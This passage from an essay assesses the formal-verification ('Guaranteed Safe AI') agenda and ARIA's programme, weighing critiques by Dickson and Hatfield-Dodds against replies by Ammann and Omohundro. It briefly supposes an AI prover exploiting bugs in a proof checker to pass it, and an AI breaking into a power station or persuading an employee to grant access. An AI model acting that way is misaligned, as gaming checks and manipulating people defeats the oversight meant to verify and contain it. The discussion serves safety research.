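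Andrew Dickson made a similar argument in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but thought many of the greatest challenges come earlier, in modelling and specification. If solving those challenges requires a superintelligent AI, the help will arrive too late. Ammann replied that AI can assist with the earlier steps too, by drafting parts of a model or pointing out surprising consequences of a rule.

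Later evidence partly supports both of them. The experiments with mathematics textbooks showed that AI has become much better at translating statements into formal language, but those statements already had a precise meaning. In a 2026 thesis, Ammann also expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, and people will need better tools for auditing them. So the number of V9 results will probably grow quickly and outpace the slow growth in the number of people who can judge what those results cover.

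Stronger provers also create a new problem for V9. An AI that searches for anything the checker will accept may find a bug in the checker instead of a proof. A checker that has worked well for mathematicians for years may not be reliable enough for use with such an AI. ARIA includes proof checkers in the software it wants teams to verify.

### The argument about demonstrations

Hatfield-Dodds objected that advocates switch between closed domains and general AI, and also called the agenda "vaporware" in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Hatfield-Dodds wanted a demonstration project and did not find further papers convincing, even detailed ones.

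Another commenter thought this unfair because the paper was less than a year old, ARIA and others were funding projects that would serve as tests, and no researcher the commenter knew of had promised a major project for 2024. Several of those researchers wanted to clarify the concepts first and wait for AI to get better at formal work. But the commenter agreed that there were no compelling demonstrations yet. Omohundro also replied, predicting that AI would soon make theorem proving and verified software powerful and widely available. His forecast has been good for theorem proving.

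A proof that a drone can't cause harm, or that a DNA synthesiser can't make smallpox, would be worth a great deal of money. Dickson argued that if such proofs were remotely practical, several real examples would come to mind, and none do. This is reasonable, but how strong the argument is depends on why the examples are missing. For software, the obstacle was largely the cost of expert labour, which AI is now reducing, so the past shortage of verified programs is weak evidence about the next few years. Dickson's argument still mostly holds for drones and DNA, because much of the obstacle there is that nobody has a good enough model or a precise enough rule, and cheaper proofs don't change that.

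Demonstrations since then fit this division. AI systems have produced machine-checked proofs of major mathematical results, and verification tools have settled hard questions about small neural networks. Tegmark's team is working on a formally verified version of the messaging app Signal. ARIA's cybersecurity teams were due to face their first attacks in October 2026, according to its call for proposals. Dalrymple set out in 2024 to demonstrate an AI system that manages something like a power grid better than existing methods do, with a quantitative guarantee. None of this work does that, and ARIA has dropped the funding call that was meant to lead to such a demonstration.

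By moving to cybersecurity, ARIA in effect accepted half of Hatfield-Dodds's complaint, since software is one of the most closed domains it could have chosen. It also limited its claims to match. In its call for proposals, ARIA estimates that 30% to 40% of cyberattack losses don't depend on phishing, other ways of tricking people, or compromised suppliers, so even perfectly verified software would not prevent most of the losses.

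People disagree about whether this still counts as AI safety. One commenter on Ammann's post welcomed better software security but said it was "not really an AI safety agenda". Another answered that a company's efforts to control its AI are worth little if a hostile government can steal a copy. ARIA's call partly supports that answer, because it invites proposals for protecting the computers that run AI models, including the models' weights.

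Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for making AI itself safe. Ordinary programs won't match machine learning at the tasks it does best, so companies will keep using neural networks for those. A system that only gives advice is also easy to turn into one that acts, because anybody can ask it for the best next step, send the answer to a robot and repeat. Both points seem right. A verified firewall makes it harder for an AI to break into a power station, but doesn't stop the AI from trying, or from persuading an employee to give it access.

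A convincing demonstration in software could well arrive before the programme ends, but a physical one looks unlikely by then. Ammann has left open whether ARIA will launch another call for applications in 2027, and a team that started work on a power grid then would have less than a year to finish.
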